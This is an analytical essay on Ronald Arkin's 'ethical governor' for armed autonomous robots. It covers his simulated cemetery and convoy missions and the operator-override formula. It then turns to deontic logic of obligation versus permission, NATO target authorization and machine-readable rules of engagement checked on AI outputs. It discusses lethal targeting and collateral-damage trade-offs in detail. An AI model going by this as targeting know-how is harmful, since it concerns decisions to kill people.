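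The rating takes effect when the robot chooses its weapon. The software starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release position from which that weapon would destroy the target. It rejects any position from which firing would break a prohibition. For each of the others, it estimates what Arkin's team called "carnage", based on damage to buildings and on casualties among noncombatants, enemy fighters and friendly troops. It keeps the position with the lowest estimate. If the rating allows that much harm, the robot can fire. If it doesn't, the software moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If it runs out of weapons, the robot holds fire.

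To test this, the team made up figures for several weapons. Against a small convoy, they gave a chain gun a 2% chance of success, a Hellfire missile 20%, and a GBU-12, a 500-pound bomb, 90%. The distance at which noncombatants might be hurt was 1 foot for the gun, 20 feet for the missile and 2,000 feet for the bomb. If even the best release position for the bomb would cause medium collateral damage, the robot may still drop it at level 3. At level 2 it has to try the missile, which would endanger fewer people but probably fail to stop the convoy.

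A commander who overrates a target therefore puts civilians at greater risk, and the governor cannot detect the mistake. In the prototype, the team set the rating in advance, because there were no known high-priority targets in the area. In a real operation, a target's importance can change while the robot is on its way. A convoy carrying ammunition in the morning may be returning empty in the afternoon. Arkin listed assessing military necessity in the field among the problems he had not solved.

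### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin's team published two simulated missions that demonstrate the governor. In both, an unmanned aircraft with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs follows a set route in search of enemy forces. It has authority to attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones. Its control software proposes an attack on every enemy target it identifies. The team chose this setup so that the governor would have attacks to block, and said that a real robot's control software would probably have ethical limits of its own.

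In one mission, the aircraft finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. It identifies them with confidence, and the control software proposes to attack. The simulation treats the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the governor determines that the target is close to one. The prohibition on attacking cultural property applies, and the governor blocks the attack at step 3. Groups of soldiers were among the aircraft's authorized targets, so there may well have been an obligation to attack them, but the algorithm stopped before checking for one.

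In the other mission, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy in the second kill zone, with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out the convoy as a target, and the governor evaluates an obligating constraint, "Enemy convoys must be engaged", as true. The attack passes step 4, and the software searches for a way to carry it out.

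The software rejects one release position for the bomb because the blast would damage the hospital, which a prohibition protects. The apartment building is also off limits, but only because damaging it would cause more harm than the rating allows. If a commander raised the rating to 5, the hospital would still be protected, but the software could accept damage to the apartment building if it found no less harmful release position.

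Eventually the software finds a release position that spares both buildings, though anyone in the taxi might die. The governor allows the attack because the rating permits limited collateral damage. The team described the rating somewhat inconsistently, introducing it as level 2 and "relatively low" but calling it moderate when they explained the convoy attack. At level 2 the table allows only low collateral damage, so the software must have classified a possible death in the taxi as low collateral damage.

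The aircraft may not have needed to endanger the taxi. The software minimizes harm only for the weapon it has chosen, and it tries a less effective weapon only if the more effective one would cause too much harm. Once it had found an acceptable position for the bomb, it did not go on to evaluate a Hellfire missile, which has a far smaller blast. The missile might have spared the taxi, though by the team's figures it would have had only a 20% chance of stopping the convoy.

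These simulations show very little about the obligation requirement. In the cemetery, a prohibition stopped the attack before the governor could check for an obligation. In the convoy mission, the governor checked and found one. The robot never held fire solely because it had no obligation to attack, so both missions would have ended the same way if the team had deleted step 4 from the software.

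A useful third simulation would have presented the robot with the lone soldier, an identified enemy whom no prohibition protected and no mission rule called for killing. He would have to be inside the kill zone, because the team wrote its boundary as a prohibition and the robot would otherwise stop at step 3 again. This simulation would have been easy to run and would have shown whether the check for an obligation worked as intended, though not whether commanders would write obligations narrowly enough to spare anyone.

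Both simulations also assume that the aircraft correctly identifies what it detects. Arkin's team called this a major assumption of their research, though they expected that engineers would eventually achieve accurate identification. If the aircraft misidentified a school bus as a convoy truck, checking for an obligation would not help.

### The operator's override

Arkin's design lets a human operator overrule the governor. The formula combines the operator's override with permission to fire, using an exclusive "or" (written ⊕), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true:

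Robot may fire = OVERRIDE ⊕ PTF

| Governor's answer (PTF) | Operator's override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False | Off | Must hold |
| False | On | **May fire** |
| True | Off | May fire |
| True | On | **Must hold** |

The robot follows the governor unless the override is on, which reverses the governor's decision. The same input can therefore permit a shot that the governor has blocked or block one that it has permitted.

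This is compact, but it could be dangerous. Suppose the robot has permission to fire at a convoy truck, and the operator hears that there are prisoners in the back. She switches on the override to save them. But a second earlier, the truck pulled up beside a clinic, and the governor withdrew its permission. Although she did the right thing on the information she had, the override now reverses a refusal, and the robot may fire at the truck.

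Because the governor recalculates its answer whenever the control software proposes an action, its answer can change while the operator is making up her mind. A screen that displays the current answer would help, but not if the radio link is slow. It would be safer to give the operator separate controls for permitting a shot and for stopping one, and to let "stop" win if both are on:

Robot may fire = (PTF ∨ PERMIT) ∧ ¬STOP

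Here ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Whatever the governor has decided, pressing "stop" now means that the robot holds fire.

Arkin's formula also treats an override the same way whatever the robot's reason for refusing to fire. If the robot won't fire at the armoured farm lorry because nobody wrote a rule about it, an operator who overrides the refusal is supplying a missing authorization, which seems reasonable. But if it won't fire because the target is a hospital, the operator is telling it to ignore the law of war. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a program, separate from the formula, that may solve part of this problem. It is designed to manage overrides and to make operators accept responsibility before a mission.

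Many of the project's survey respondents might have objected to the override. According to Arkin, 59% thought autonomous robots should be entitled to refuse orders they judge unethical. Under the override formula, the robot can refuse only until the operator insists. But a robot that nobody could overrule would be a serious problem if its constraints were wrong or its sensors failed, so it isn't obvious that the design should have followed the majority. A one-way override, which lets operators stop the robot but never lets them cancel a prohibition, would partly satisfy both concerns, though it wouldn't settle what to do about the lorry.

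### What became of the project

In September 2009 Arkin told the Army that his team had completed all the goals of the three-year project. They had built prototypes of the governor and of the program that advises operators about their responsibility, as well as a simple model of guilt that changed the robot's behaviour according to its simulated emotional state. They demonstrated all of these in MissionLab, the laboratory's software for planning and simulating robot missions. MissionLab can also run physical robots, according to the project's web page, Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, but the governor's two published missions used a simulated aircraft.

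The project was small for such an ambitious goal. The final report lists a tenth of Arkin's time, half the time of each of three graduate students, and some of an undergraduate's. Arkin gave more than two dozen talks about the work, including one for an Army Science Board study of armed ground robots, and published the full design in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. The cemetery and convoy simulations don't test his larger claim about robots and human soldiers, since they included no human crew for comparison.

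The Army paid for the research but may not have planned to use the results. The final report carries a notice that its views are not an official Army position. Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, reported that it was unclear when the Defense Department intended to use Arkin's system, "if ever".

Arkin later pointed to a likely reason for the lack of interest. In a talk some years after the project, he listed the military's motives for developing robots: to do the same job with fewer soldiers, to fight over larger areas, to strike at longer range and to lose fewer of its own people. He noted that reducing ethical violations was not yet among them. None of the listed motives gives an army much reason to want a robot that passes up lawful targets when its mission doesn't call for killing them.

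Arkin's group also adapted the ethical governor for health care. When Weng asked him in an interview for the website Robohub whether the design could also regulate service robots, Arkin said he believed so and that his group had already developed an "intervening" version. The National Science Foundation funded work on the ethical architecture as part of research on robots for people with Parkinson's disease.

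## Is the condition an obligation or a permission?

Arkin called his positive condition an obligation, but the formula that contains it determines whether the robot is permitted to fire. The difference matters to a commander. If "Enemy convoys must be engaged" is an obligation, a robot that lets a truck drive past has disobeyed an order, whereas if the rule is only a permission, the robot has passed up an opportunity. Philosophers and computer scientists study this difference in deontic logic, the logic of "must" and "may".

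### The logic of "must" and "may"

Deontic logic adds three operators to ordinary logic. If p stands for an act, such as firing at a truck, they work like this:

- Op means that p is obligatory.
- Fp means that p is forbidden. This is the same as O¬p, a duty not to do p.
- Pp means that p is permitted. Standard deontic logic, the usual textbook system, treats this as ¬O¬p, the absence of any duty not to do p.

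The standard system also contains the principle Op → Pp, meaning that whatever is obligatory is permitted. An order that obliges a robot to attack a convoy therefore also permits the attack, so any obligation can serve as an authorization. The reverse doesn't hold, because permission to attack convoys creates no duty to attack them.

No rule forbids shooting the lone soldier in the field, so the shot is permitted under the standard definition of "permitted", just as it is under the prohibition-only rule. To describe the licensing rule, we need another kind of permission.

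The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished weak from strong permission in *Norm and Action* (1963). An act is weakly permitted when no norm forbids it. It is strongly permitted when, in addition, an authority has considered the act and decided to allow it. The Argentine legal theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin defined both kinds relative to a particular body of norms. For them, an act is weakly permitted if the norms don't imply a prohibition on it, and strongly permitted if the norms imply one that allows it.

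Alchourrón and Bulygin used this distinction against the maxim that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. The maxim is trivially true by definition if "permitted" means weakly permitted, but false wherever the norms have a gap if it means strongly permitted. The robot's rules had such a gap for the conscripts who had thrown away their rifles and were walking home. The rules weakly permitted the robot to shoot them, but nobody had decided to allow it.

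Von Wright's definition of strong permission requires that no norm forbids the act, whereas Alchourrón and Bulygin's allows a badly written code to permit and forbid the same act. The licensing rule as a whole matches von Wright's definition, but an authorization on its own matches Alchourrón and Bulygin's, because it can exist alongside a prohibition.

### How permissions follow from a body of norms

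A robot needs a procedure for working out what its norms permit. Makinson and van der Torre developed one in *Permission from an Input/Output Perspective* (2003) using input/output logic, in which facts go in and duties come out. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre extended it to a family of such logics in *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* (2024).

In this framework, a norm is a pair (a, x), which means that if a is the case, x ought to be the case. One simple system calculates duties with the formula

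O(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A)))

Here A is the set of facts, G is the set of norms, and Cn means "everything that follows logically from". The software first derives what follows from the facts. It then finds every norm whose condition is among the results, collects the duties those norms impose, and derives what follows from those duties.

Suppose the robot has two prohibitions, (near a hospital, don't fire) and (civilian, don't fire), and one explicit permission, (convoy vehicle, fire). When it meets the lone enemy soldier in an empty field, neither prohibition applies, so the software derives no duty to hold fire and the shot is weakly permitted. The shot is not strongly permitted, because the explicit permission covers only convoy vehicles. Firing on a convoy truck on an empty road would be permitted in both senses.

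Makinson and van der Torre call these "negative" and "positive" permission, and they found that positive permission comes in two forms. Static permission is for people judging a particular act under the current norms. It behaves like a weakened obligation. Two obligations normally imply an obligation to do both things, but two permissions don't imply permission to do both. A commander who allows a robot to use its missile, and also allows it to use its bomb, has not necessarily allowed it to use both on the same truck.

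Dynamic permission limits what the people who write the norms can forbid without contradicting a permission they have already given. For example, a robot may have permission to attack convoys on the river road when a staff officer adds a ban on firing within half a mile of the river. If the road follows the bank all the way, the robot can never use its permission. Software that tested for dynamic permission could warn the officer of the conflict before the mission.

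### Two readings of Arkin's rule

Arkin's definition supports reading the condition as an obligation. He wrote that an obligating constraint requires a behavior to produce lethal force in a given situation. (In robotics, a behavior is a module of the control software that turns sensor readings into responses.) In the algorithm his team published, a comment beside the test for obligations reads "lethal response required by ROE" (rules of engagement).

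However, the ethical governor doesn't enforce any such requirement. It can pass on, modify or suppress a shot that the control software has proposed, but it can't start one. Suppose a fault stops the control software from ever proposing attacks on trucks. If a convoy of enemy trucks drives past on an empty road, the robot does nothing, even though the obligating constraint fits the situation exactly. The governor runs its tests only when it receives a proposal, so it wouldn't record that the robot had failed to fire.

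The governor can also block a shot after finding an obligation to fire, if every way of taking the shot would cause too much harm. Someone with a duty to attack would normally need an excuse for not attacking, but blocking the shot is a routine result for the governor.

In the governor, an obligating constraint works as a strong permission, a positive norm that allows a proposed shot if it passes the other tests. The two published simulations couldn't show the difference between a duty and a permission, because the team had set the control software to propose an attack on every enemy it identified. The simulated aircraft attacked the convoy because of that setting, not because a constraint obliged it to.

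Both readings could be right about different parts of a finished robot. Since Arkin's definition is about behaviors, the same constraint might oblige the control software to propose an attack and permit the governor to pass it, although the governor needs only the permission.

Arkin explained that he chose "obligated" as a stronger version of the "permissive" measures found in rules of engagement. Taken literally, the word would make his rule stricter than the licensing rule. An order such as "engage convoys at your discretion" would permit an attack under the licensing rule, but under Arkin's rule the robot would have to hold fire because the order doesn't require the attack.

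The prototype can't distinguish an obligation from a permission. Its format for constraints allows only two types, prohibition and obligation, so a commander who wants to permit attacks on convoys without requiring them can only record this as an obligation. The governor would then treat it like any other obligation. The stronger word, "obligation", therefore doesn't reduce the number of shots the robot may take, unless it changes what commanders decide to write.

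An officer who has to write "must" may think harder about whether the mission needs these people dead than one who only has to write "may". But requiring "must" could also have the opposite effect, because if "may" never unlocks the weapon, an officer who wants to keep the option of attacking has to order the attack. Arkin's simulations had no commanders writing orders, so they provide no evidence about which effect would be larger.

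### When an order and a prohibition conflict

Suppose the enemy convoy parks beside a hospital. The robot has an order to engage convoys and a rule against attacking near hospitals, and both apply. Let e stand for "the robot attacks this convoy". Standard deontic logic then runs into trouble in five lines:

1. Oe (the order)
2. O¬e (the prohibition)
3. Oe → Pe (whatever is obligatory is permitted)
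4. Pe (from lines 1 and 3)
5. ¬O¬e (from line 4, by the definition of P)

Lines 2 and 5 contradict each other. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a program that reasoned this way could derive a duty to bomb the hospital.

Removing the principle in line 3 wouldn't solve the problem. Standard deontic logic also lets us combine duties, so Oe and O¬e give O(e ∧ ¬e), a duty to both attack and not attack. Anything follows from a contradiction, and in this logic anything that follows from a duty is also a duty. Everything is then obligatory, a result logicians call deontic explosion.

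An obvious repair is to combine two duties only if the robot could fulfil both in the situation. Olszewski and colleagues point out that this still fails in some systems because of Van Fraassen's paradox. Suppose the robot has a duty to attack the convoy. Attacking the convoy logically implies attacking the convoy or bombing the village, so a system that extends duties to their logical consequences gives the robot a duty to do one or the other. The robot can fulfil both this duty and the duty not to attack the convoy, so the system combines them, but the only way to fulfil both is to bomb the village. This problem led logicians to design systems in which a duty doesn't extend to everything that follows from it.

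Calling the order a permission doesn't remove the conflict either. In standard deontic logic, Pe means ¬O¬e, which directly contradicts the prohibition. Input/output logic had a similar difficulty, because under the 2003 theory an explicit permission that clashes with a code's obligations makes the whole code inconsistent. In *A theory of permission based on the notion of derogation*, Stolpe (2010) proposed a major change to that theory, basing permission on derogation, the legal term for partly repealing a rule.

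Several logicians have developed the related idea that a strong permission is an exception to a duty. In the version Olszewski and colleagues use, something is obligatory if it follows from the norms and no strong permission allows the contrary. This suits many everyday rules, but it would be disastrous in the robot. The robot has a duty not to fire near hospitals. If its permission to attack convoys counted as an exception to that duty, it could attack the convoy beside the hospital.

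Arkin's design gives prohibitions priority over obligations. His team described the prohibitions as "inviolable", so no order can create an exception to them. This is right for the law of war, but it is inconvenient when a commander wants to make an exception to her own rule, as in "hold fire east of the river, except at convoys". She can't do this by adding an obligation to attack convoys, so she has to write the exception into the prohibition itself.

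There are two better ways to remove the contradiction. One is to treat the order as defeasible, which means it creates a duty only if nothing defeats it. The contradiction arises because we assumed that a rule about convoys also covers convoys beside hospitals. Every system that Olszewski and colleagues study makes this kind of assumption, which they call strengthening the input, and they say they left defeasible norms aside. If we drop the assumption and read the order as "engage convoys unless a prohibition applies", the robot has no duty to attack beside the hospital, so line 1 and the contradiction both disappear.

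The other way, which Arkin's prototype uses, is to check the prohibitions first and stop if one applies. The design allowed for deontic logic, but the team wrote the prototype's constraints in propositional logic, which has no operators for "must" and "may", so the software never derives Oe or O¬e.

The robot holds fire either way, but investigators might judge it differently. If the order is defeasible, the robot had no duty to attack. If the software merely stopped at the prohibition, "Enemy convoys must be engaged" remains in its memory without qualification, and someone who read only that line could conclude that the robot had disobeyed.

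### An order to neutralize is not yet an order to kill

Suppose a commander orders an armed robot to neutralize a convoy. The robot could destroy the trucks and kill their crews, disable the engines, or block the road so that troops can capture everyone. Let k, d and c stand for killing, disabling and capturing. The order creates the duty O(k ∨ d ∨ c), an obligation that the robot can fulfil in any of the three ways. This doesn't imply O(k), so the order doesn't require the robot to kill anyone.

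In standard deontic logic, a duty to do k, d or c implies only that at least one of them is permitted, so the order doesn't establish that killing is permitted. In ordinary speech, "or" often gives permission to choose either option, as when a host offers tea or coffee. Logicians call this free-choice permission. But if we add it to the standard system, permission to disable the trucks implies permission to disable the trucks or bomb the village, which then implies permission to bomb the village. Designers shouldn't let software infer permission to kill from an order that only specifies a result.

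The order would require killing if every other method were impossible or forbidden, so its meaning depends on the robot's equipment. Arkin's simulated aircraft carried missiles and bombs and could hardly have captured anyone. A ground robot with a road barrier could carry out the same order without firing. If software treats "neutralize" as authority to kill whenever the robot has no nonlethal tool, the officer who equips the robot helps decide whether the drivers live.

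Arkin's team planned to have the software compare responses ranging from doing nothing to using different weapons and firing patterns. The prototype considered only weapons, targeting patterns and release positions, and only after the governor had decided that lethal force was obligatory. It could choose a less destructive weapon, but not a nonlethal response such as a roadblock.

To support lethal force, an order must therefore name it as a means, identify the permitted targets, and state whether the robot must try something else first. "Stop the convoy" does not fully meet any of these conditions, but "Stop the convoy; you may use lethal force against its trucks and armed escort if they drive through the roadblock" meets all three. A commander can also use such wording to require capture where it is feasible, without waiting for lawyers to settle whether the law already requires it.

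### Missed shots and discretion

Suppose a convoy truck passes the robot on an empty road. The robot has identified it, no prohibition applies, and an order covers it, but the control software proposes no attack. The truck delivers its ammunition, which the enemy uses to kill friendly soldiers. Has the robot failed in a duty?

If military necessity creates an obligation to fire, a robot that holds fire when an attack is necessary has breached its order, although it is unclear when the breach occurred if the order set no deadline. If necessity only permits firing, the robot may have made a serious mistake, but it broke no rule. Investigators might still blame the people who programmed it or sent it on an unsuitable mission.

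A robot with duties also needs instructions for what to do after it fails to fulfil them, which logicians call contrary-to-duty norms. Olszewski and colleagues give the example that you should not travel to Paris, but if you do, you are allowed to fly. For the robot, the norms might be "attack the convoy" and "if you have not attacked it, report its position". A system without a consistency check would combine them into a duty to attack the convoy and report it as not attacked. The check prevents this because the robot can't satisfy both parts while it still hasn't attacked.

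The main danger of reading the condition as an obligation is that it makes restraint look like disobedience. Engineers who count every missed attack as a fault have a reason to lower the certainty the robot needs before it identifies a target. This would reduce missed attacks on trucks but increase attacks on school buses. A permission creates less of this pressure, though commanders disappointed by a cautious robot could still ask for one that fires more readily.

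The duty reading also leaves less room for discretion. An act is optional when one may either do it or not do it (Pp and P¬p), and a duty rules out P¬p. Suppose an intelligence officer wants the first truck to pass so that the robot can follow it to the depot. The robot can let the truck go if its order permits attacks on convoys, but if the order requires them, somebody has to change it first. Real military orders come in both forms. The U.S. Army's "engage" order, for example, can either direct or authorize an attack.

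If an order only permits attacks, the robot's software decides which of the permitted people to kill, and a commander might later claim that the choice was never his. An order that requires an attack on a particular truck leaves him no such excuse. This is probably the best argument for Arkin's stronger word, given how much he cared about accountability. But a signed permission also identifies the commander who gave it and chose how many people it covered. He can also limit the robot's discretion by permitting attacks on fewer targets, without ordering it to attack any of them.

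Some robots do need duties. A machine that protects a ship from missiles fails if it does nothing about an incoming one, even if it breaks no rule. Its designers could write two rules, an authorization and a duty to defend the ship. The governor would check the authorization before each shot, and the control software would use the duty when deciding what to propose. The duty could then make the machine propose a shot, but it couldn't unlock the weapon by itself.

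## How can an authorization for a particular target be written and issued?

Before a robot can fire on a convoy truck under the licensing rule, someone has to turn the commander's permission into data that the ethical governor can check. Arkin's prototype stored each constraint as a short record, using the same layout for obligations and prohibitions.

### The prototype's constraint record

The record has seven fields:

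- Type: obligation or prohibition.
- Origin: the body of rules that the constraint comes from, such as the law of war.
- Active: whether the constraint applies on the current mission.
- Brief description: a short name, such as "Cultural Proximity Prohibition".
- Full description: the text of the rule in ordinary language.
- Classification: a label, such as "proportionality", that affects only the order of processing.
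- Logical form: the condition that the software tests.

The governor uses only the type, the active flag and the logical form to determine whether the robot may fire. The origin and the two descriptions are for people to read.

The logical form combines simple statements about the target, as in the rule on cultural property. A commander could authorize attacks on convoys in the same way, with a condition like "the target is identified, it is a convoy, and it is in the kill zone". The format therefore works quite well for specifying a kind of target and a place.

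The record has no field for a named target. A commander who wants the robot to attack one particular truck would need a new statement, such as "the target is truck 4", and software that could detect when it was true. The origin field doesn't identify the officer who issued the order, although Arkin wanted investigators to be able to trace a killing to a person. The record can't limit an authorization to one weapon, because the software selects the weapon later from everything the robot carries. A commander can state the purpose of the attack only in the descriptions, so the governor can't determine when an attack would no longer serve that purpose.

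Arkin's team required "two-key" permission to change the long-term memory, which holds the law of war. But the team did not set that requirement for the short-term memory, which holds the obligations, the only records that can unlock the weapon.

### How armed forces authorize targets

Armed forces keep much fuller records of the targets they plan to attack. The 2021 edition of *AJP-3.9*, NATO's doctrine for joint targeting, sets out the process. The North Atlantic Council, where the member governments sit, approves broad sets of targets. Analysts then look within those sets for particular facilities, people, equipment, organizations or "virtual" entities and put them on a candidate list. They record each candidate's identity, description, location, function and significance.

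A board then decides whether to validate each candidate. The commander of the force chairs it, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff. The board checks that attacking the target would comply with the law and the rules of engagement, and would serve the commander's objectives. If the target passes, it goes on the joint target list.

Even then, nobody has authorized an attack. The staff still have to compare weapons and estimate the harm to civilians, and the commander has to approve a shorter, prioritized list. That list is a formal order to the air, land, naval and other components to engage the targets on it. For planned strikes, NATO already follows something like the licensing rule. A lawful target should fail validation if attacking it would not advance the commander's objectives, and Arkin's word "obligation" describes the final list fairly well because the list is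 an order.

NATO keeps separate lists for its prohibitions. The no-strike list contains places and other entities that the law or alliance policy protects. An entity can lose its protection through misuse, as when the enemy uses a church only to store weapons. But a hospital with an enemy command post inside keeps its protection while it still treats patients. The restricted target list contains valid targets with conditions, such as a limit on when or how to attack them. Each entry must state precisely what the restriction is, how long it lasts and who may lift it. Arkin's record has no fields for this information.

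The rank of the person who must approve an attack depends on the target. Commanders can delegate "target engagement authority", taking account of the kind of target, the risk, the weapon and the expected collateral damage. Sensitive targets go up to NATO's strategic level or to national governments for approval, and a government can refuse to let its own forces take part in an attack that NATO has approved. If a robot's software records only that an authorization exists, it can't check whether the officer who issued it had the power to do so.

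Forces still have to identify a target on the day of the attack, even if it was approved in advance. NATO requires "positive identification", which gives reasonable certainty about the target's function and location. For urgent targets that may appear only briefly, the commander decides beforehand what identification is required, how much collateral damage is acceptable and who can approve the attack. This is probably the closest existing model for a robot that may lose its radio link, because people make most of the decisions before anyone has found the target.

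But NATO's procedures don't cover close combat or limit self-defence. NATO also recognizes "combat engagement", in which troops attack an enemy to accomplish their mission and have no time for the targeting process. A ground robot that runs into the lone soldier in the field may well be in that position. Nobody has a file on him, and no board has considered whether killing him would serve an objective. To make the licensing rule cover such encounters, designers would have to extend a practice that armies developed mainly for planned strikes.

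Target files can also be wrong. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes a Pentagon manual's warning that careless target development can, in extreme cases, have "negative strategic repercussions". In the best-known example, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 because planners had the wrong location for the Yugoslav arms agency they meant to hit. A robot with a perfect governor would have made the same mistake if given the same coordinates.

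### Objects, classes, areas and behaviour

An authorization can specify a target as an individual object, as a member of a class, by its location, or by what it is doing, and the robot must recognize something different in each case.

To attack an individual object, the robot has to distinguish it from others of the same kind. It could read a number on a truck's door, follow the truck continuously from the place where a person identified it, or go to a stored location. Two trucks may have the same number, the robot may lose the truck behind a building and then follow a different one, and the location may be out of date.

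Some small attack drones in Ukraine don't need a written description of the target, because the pilot authorizes an attack on an object by marking it on the video. By 2025 both sides had drones whose software could then finish the attack, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link near the ground. The software tracks the marked patch of the image, but it may lose the target in smoke or switch to a similar vehicle. It may also be unable to detect that the people in the vehicle have started to surrender.

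Whether such a drone is an autonomous weapon depends on what counts as selecting a target. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) quotes the most common definition, from the US Defense Department, under which an autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The drone arguably falls outside this definition because the pilot selects the truck. The convoy robot seems to fall within it because its commander selects only a class of targets and leaves the robot to find targets in that class.

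For a class authorization, the robot has to recognize a type, such as "enemy armoured vehicle". It may match a decoy, a civilian vehicle of similar shape, or a friendly vehicle of the same model. (Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, so the model alone doesn't tell a robot which side a tank is on.)

*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes a concept for weapons that simulate their options before deciding. Its example assumes a classifier that identifies hostile armoured vehicles with 85% precision and 75% recall. Of every 100 vehicles the classifier labels hostile, 15 are something else, and it misses a quarter of the hostile armoured vehicles present. These figures are assumptions, not test results, but they illustrate how much a class authorization depends on the surroundings.

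Suppose there are 100 hostile vehicles in the area. The classifier finds 75 of them and, at 85% precision, wrongly labels about 13 other vehicles as hostile. The robot then moves to an area with the same number of hostile vehicles but ten times as many others. If the classifier mislabels other vehicles at the same rate, it labels about 132 of them as hostile, and its precision falls to 75/(75 + 132), or about 36%. Most of the vehicles that match the authorization are then not hostile, even though neither the authorization nor the classifier has changed.

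An area authorization needs accurate positions for the robot and the target. A robot that misjudges a target's direction by one degree at a range of two kilometres misplaces it by about 35 metres, and could mistakenly place a farmhouse inside the boundary. Jamming satellite navigation can cause much larger errors.

Armed forces seldom treat a target's presence in an area as sufficient authorization to attack it. A kill box is a block of space that commanders set aside to make attacks inside it easier to coordinate. Arkin and colleagues cite an account in which an armed drone could release weapons in a kill box only after properly identifying the target and obtaining authority to fire. Their prototype similarly forbids attacks outside the kill zone and still requires an obligation to fire inside it. An authorization to "engage anything in the zone" would require the robot to recognize only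 a target's position.

Hostile fire is the most common behavioural ground for shooting. The robot has to work out that somebody fired, who it was and at whom they were shooting. Microphones may locate the shot, but they can't identify who fired it, and the shooter may have left by the time the robot aims. A farmer shooting at birds, guests firing into the air at a wedding and friendly troops returning fire can all produce a similar signal. Because nobody knows who will open fire, nobody can validate individual targets in advance. The commander can only approve a description of the behaviour, so the wording and the sensors matter more than they do in a planned strike.

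### A complete record for one truck

Suppose the enemy has one truck left that carries a folding bridge, and its tanks can't cross a river without it. A commander permits a ground robot to attack the truck before it reaches the bank. An invented record for this order might contain the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | A-31 |
| Type | Permission |
| Target | One bridge truck, with the number 4 on its door |
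| People covered | The crew, while they are in the truck |
| Place | The river road, between the quarry and the bank |
| Purpose | Stop enemy tanks from crossing the river |
| Test of purpose | The bridge is still on the truck |
| Permitted weapon | Machine gun |
| Required first | Lower the road barrier, and fire only if the truck drives through it |
| Certainty required | 95% for the whole description |
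| Evidence | Drone photographs in the target folder |
| Issued by | Major Ruiz, under authority delegated in brigade order 7 |
| Legal review | Captain Osei |
| Translated into logic by | Sergeant Lind |
| Accepted by | Lieutenant Haas, the robot's operator |
| Valid | 04:00 to 10:00, unless withdrawn |
| Active | Yes |

If x is a possible target and w is a weapon, the logical condition is:

A31(x, w) = Truck4(x) ∧ OnRiverRoad(x) ∧ HasBridge(x) ∧ PassedBarrier(x) ∧ (w = machine gun) ∧ Valid

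In words, the authorization applies if x is the right truck, is on the river road, still has the bridge and has driven through the barrier, and if the weapon is the machine gun and the record is in force. The robot must then check its prohibitions, so if A-31 is its only authorization:

MayFire(x, w) = A31(x, w) ∧ (no prohibition applies to firing w at x)

"HasBridge" makes permission to fire depend on whether the bridge is on the truck. The robot may be able to detect this, though it can't judge whether destroying the truck would affect the river crossing. If the crew have already unloaded the bridge, destroying the truck no longer serves the purpose and the robot must hold fire. The convoy rule in Arkin's prototype had no comparable test, so it would match both empty and full trucks. The test is only a proxy for military necessity, because the robot would keep its permission to attack the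 truck even if the enemy found another bridge and the truck no longer mattered.

The record also covers the crew only while they are in the truck. If the driver jumps out and runs into a field, he is in much the same position as the lone soldier, and the robot needs another authorization to shoot at him.

The certainty requirement applies to the whole description because the robot can be more certain of each part than of all the parts together. Suppose it is 95% sure that it has read the number correctly and 95% sure that the bridge is on board. If the two judgements are independent, it is only about 90% sure that both are right (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025). Arkin's design sets a threshold for each class of target, which would not account for this drop in certainty.

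A detailed record can prevent the robot from attacking the intended target. If mud covers the number on the truck's door, the robot must hold fire, and the tanks may cross the river. A commander who expects mud could authorize an attack on any truck carrying a folding bridge on that road, but the robot could then attack an identical truck that friendly troops had captured.

The governor can't determine from its sensors whether Major Ruiz issued the order, but it could check the record for a digital signature, a code that only her key can produce. It could also compare her name with a list of officers who hold the necessary authority. These checks would block a forged record, but they wouldn't stop a bad order from an officer with that authority.

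### Rules of engagement that software can read

Engineers have proposed several ways to put military rules into a form that software can apply. These methods differ mainly in how much they leave to a language model.

The approach closest to Arkin's is a constraint language, a precise notation for rules. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes languages that can specify which classes of action need prior authorization. A checker enforces the rules on an AI model's proposed actions, much as the ethical governor does. The paper also describes "behavioral contracts", under which a system must follow a rule with at least a stated probability. These suit a model whose output varies, but they would be a poor basis for an authorization to kill, because a system that complied 99% of the time could still break the rule ten times in a thousand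 runs.

*Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) puts the rules into the robots' motion controls. It describes a team of robots that pursue an intruder and can switch between modes, including "capture" and "neutralize". The software steers the robots towards the target in the same way in both modes, and only a safety filter differs. In capture mode, the filter strictly enforces a safe distance from the target, and the experiments count a capture when at least two robots are within a set radius. An order to capture therefore changes what the robots can physically do, whereas a written instruction might only change what a planner proposes. The modes don't determine whether the robots should be pursuing the intruder at all.

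Other researchers let a language model interpret rules written in ordinary English. In *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) simulated a military checkpoint with four gates, drones and ground robots. They stored the operating rules in a structured file. One rule required the system to verify the identity of a vehicle's occupants before escalating. When a command arrives, the software picks the three rules whose wording most resembles it and gives them to the model, together with the robots' positions. The model writes a plan and then, with different instructions, judges whether the plan complies with the rules.

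They gave ten commands to each of four small open models. Gemma-2B, the smallest, succeeded on all ten. LLaMA-3.1-8B succeeded on 80% according to the model acting as judge, but on 70% under a stricter standard that required every action and rule to be exactly right. Qwen-2.5-7B did worst and failed in the category that tested compliance with policy. The average time from command to completed action ranged from 4.17 seconds for Gemma to 6.79 seconds for Qwen.

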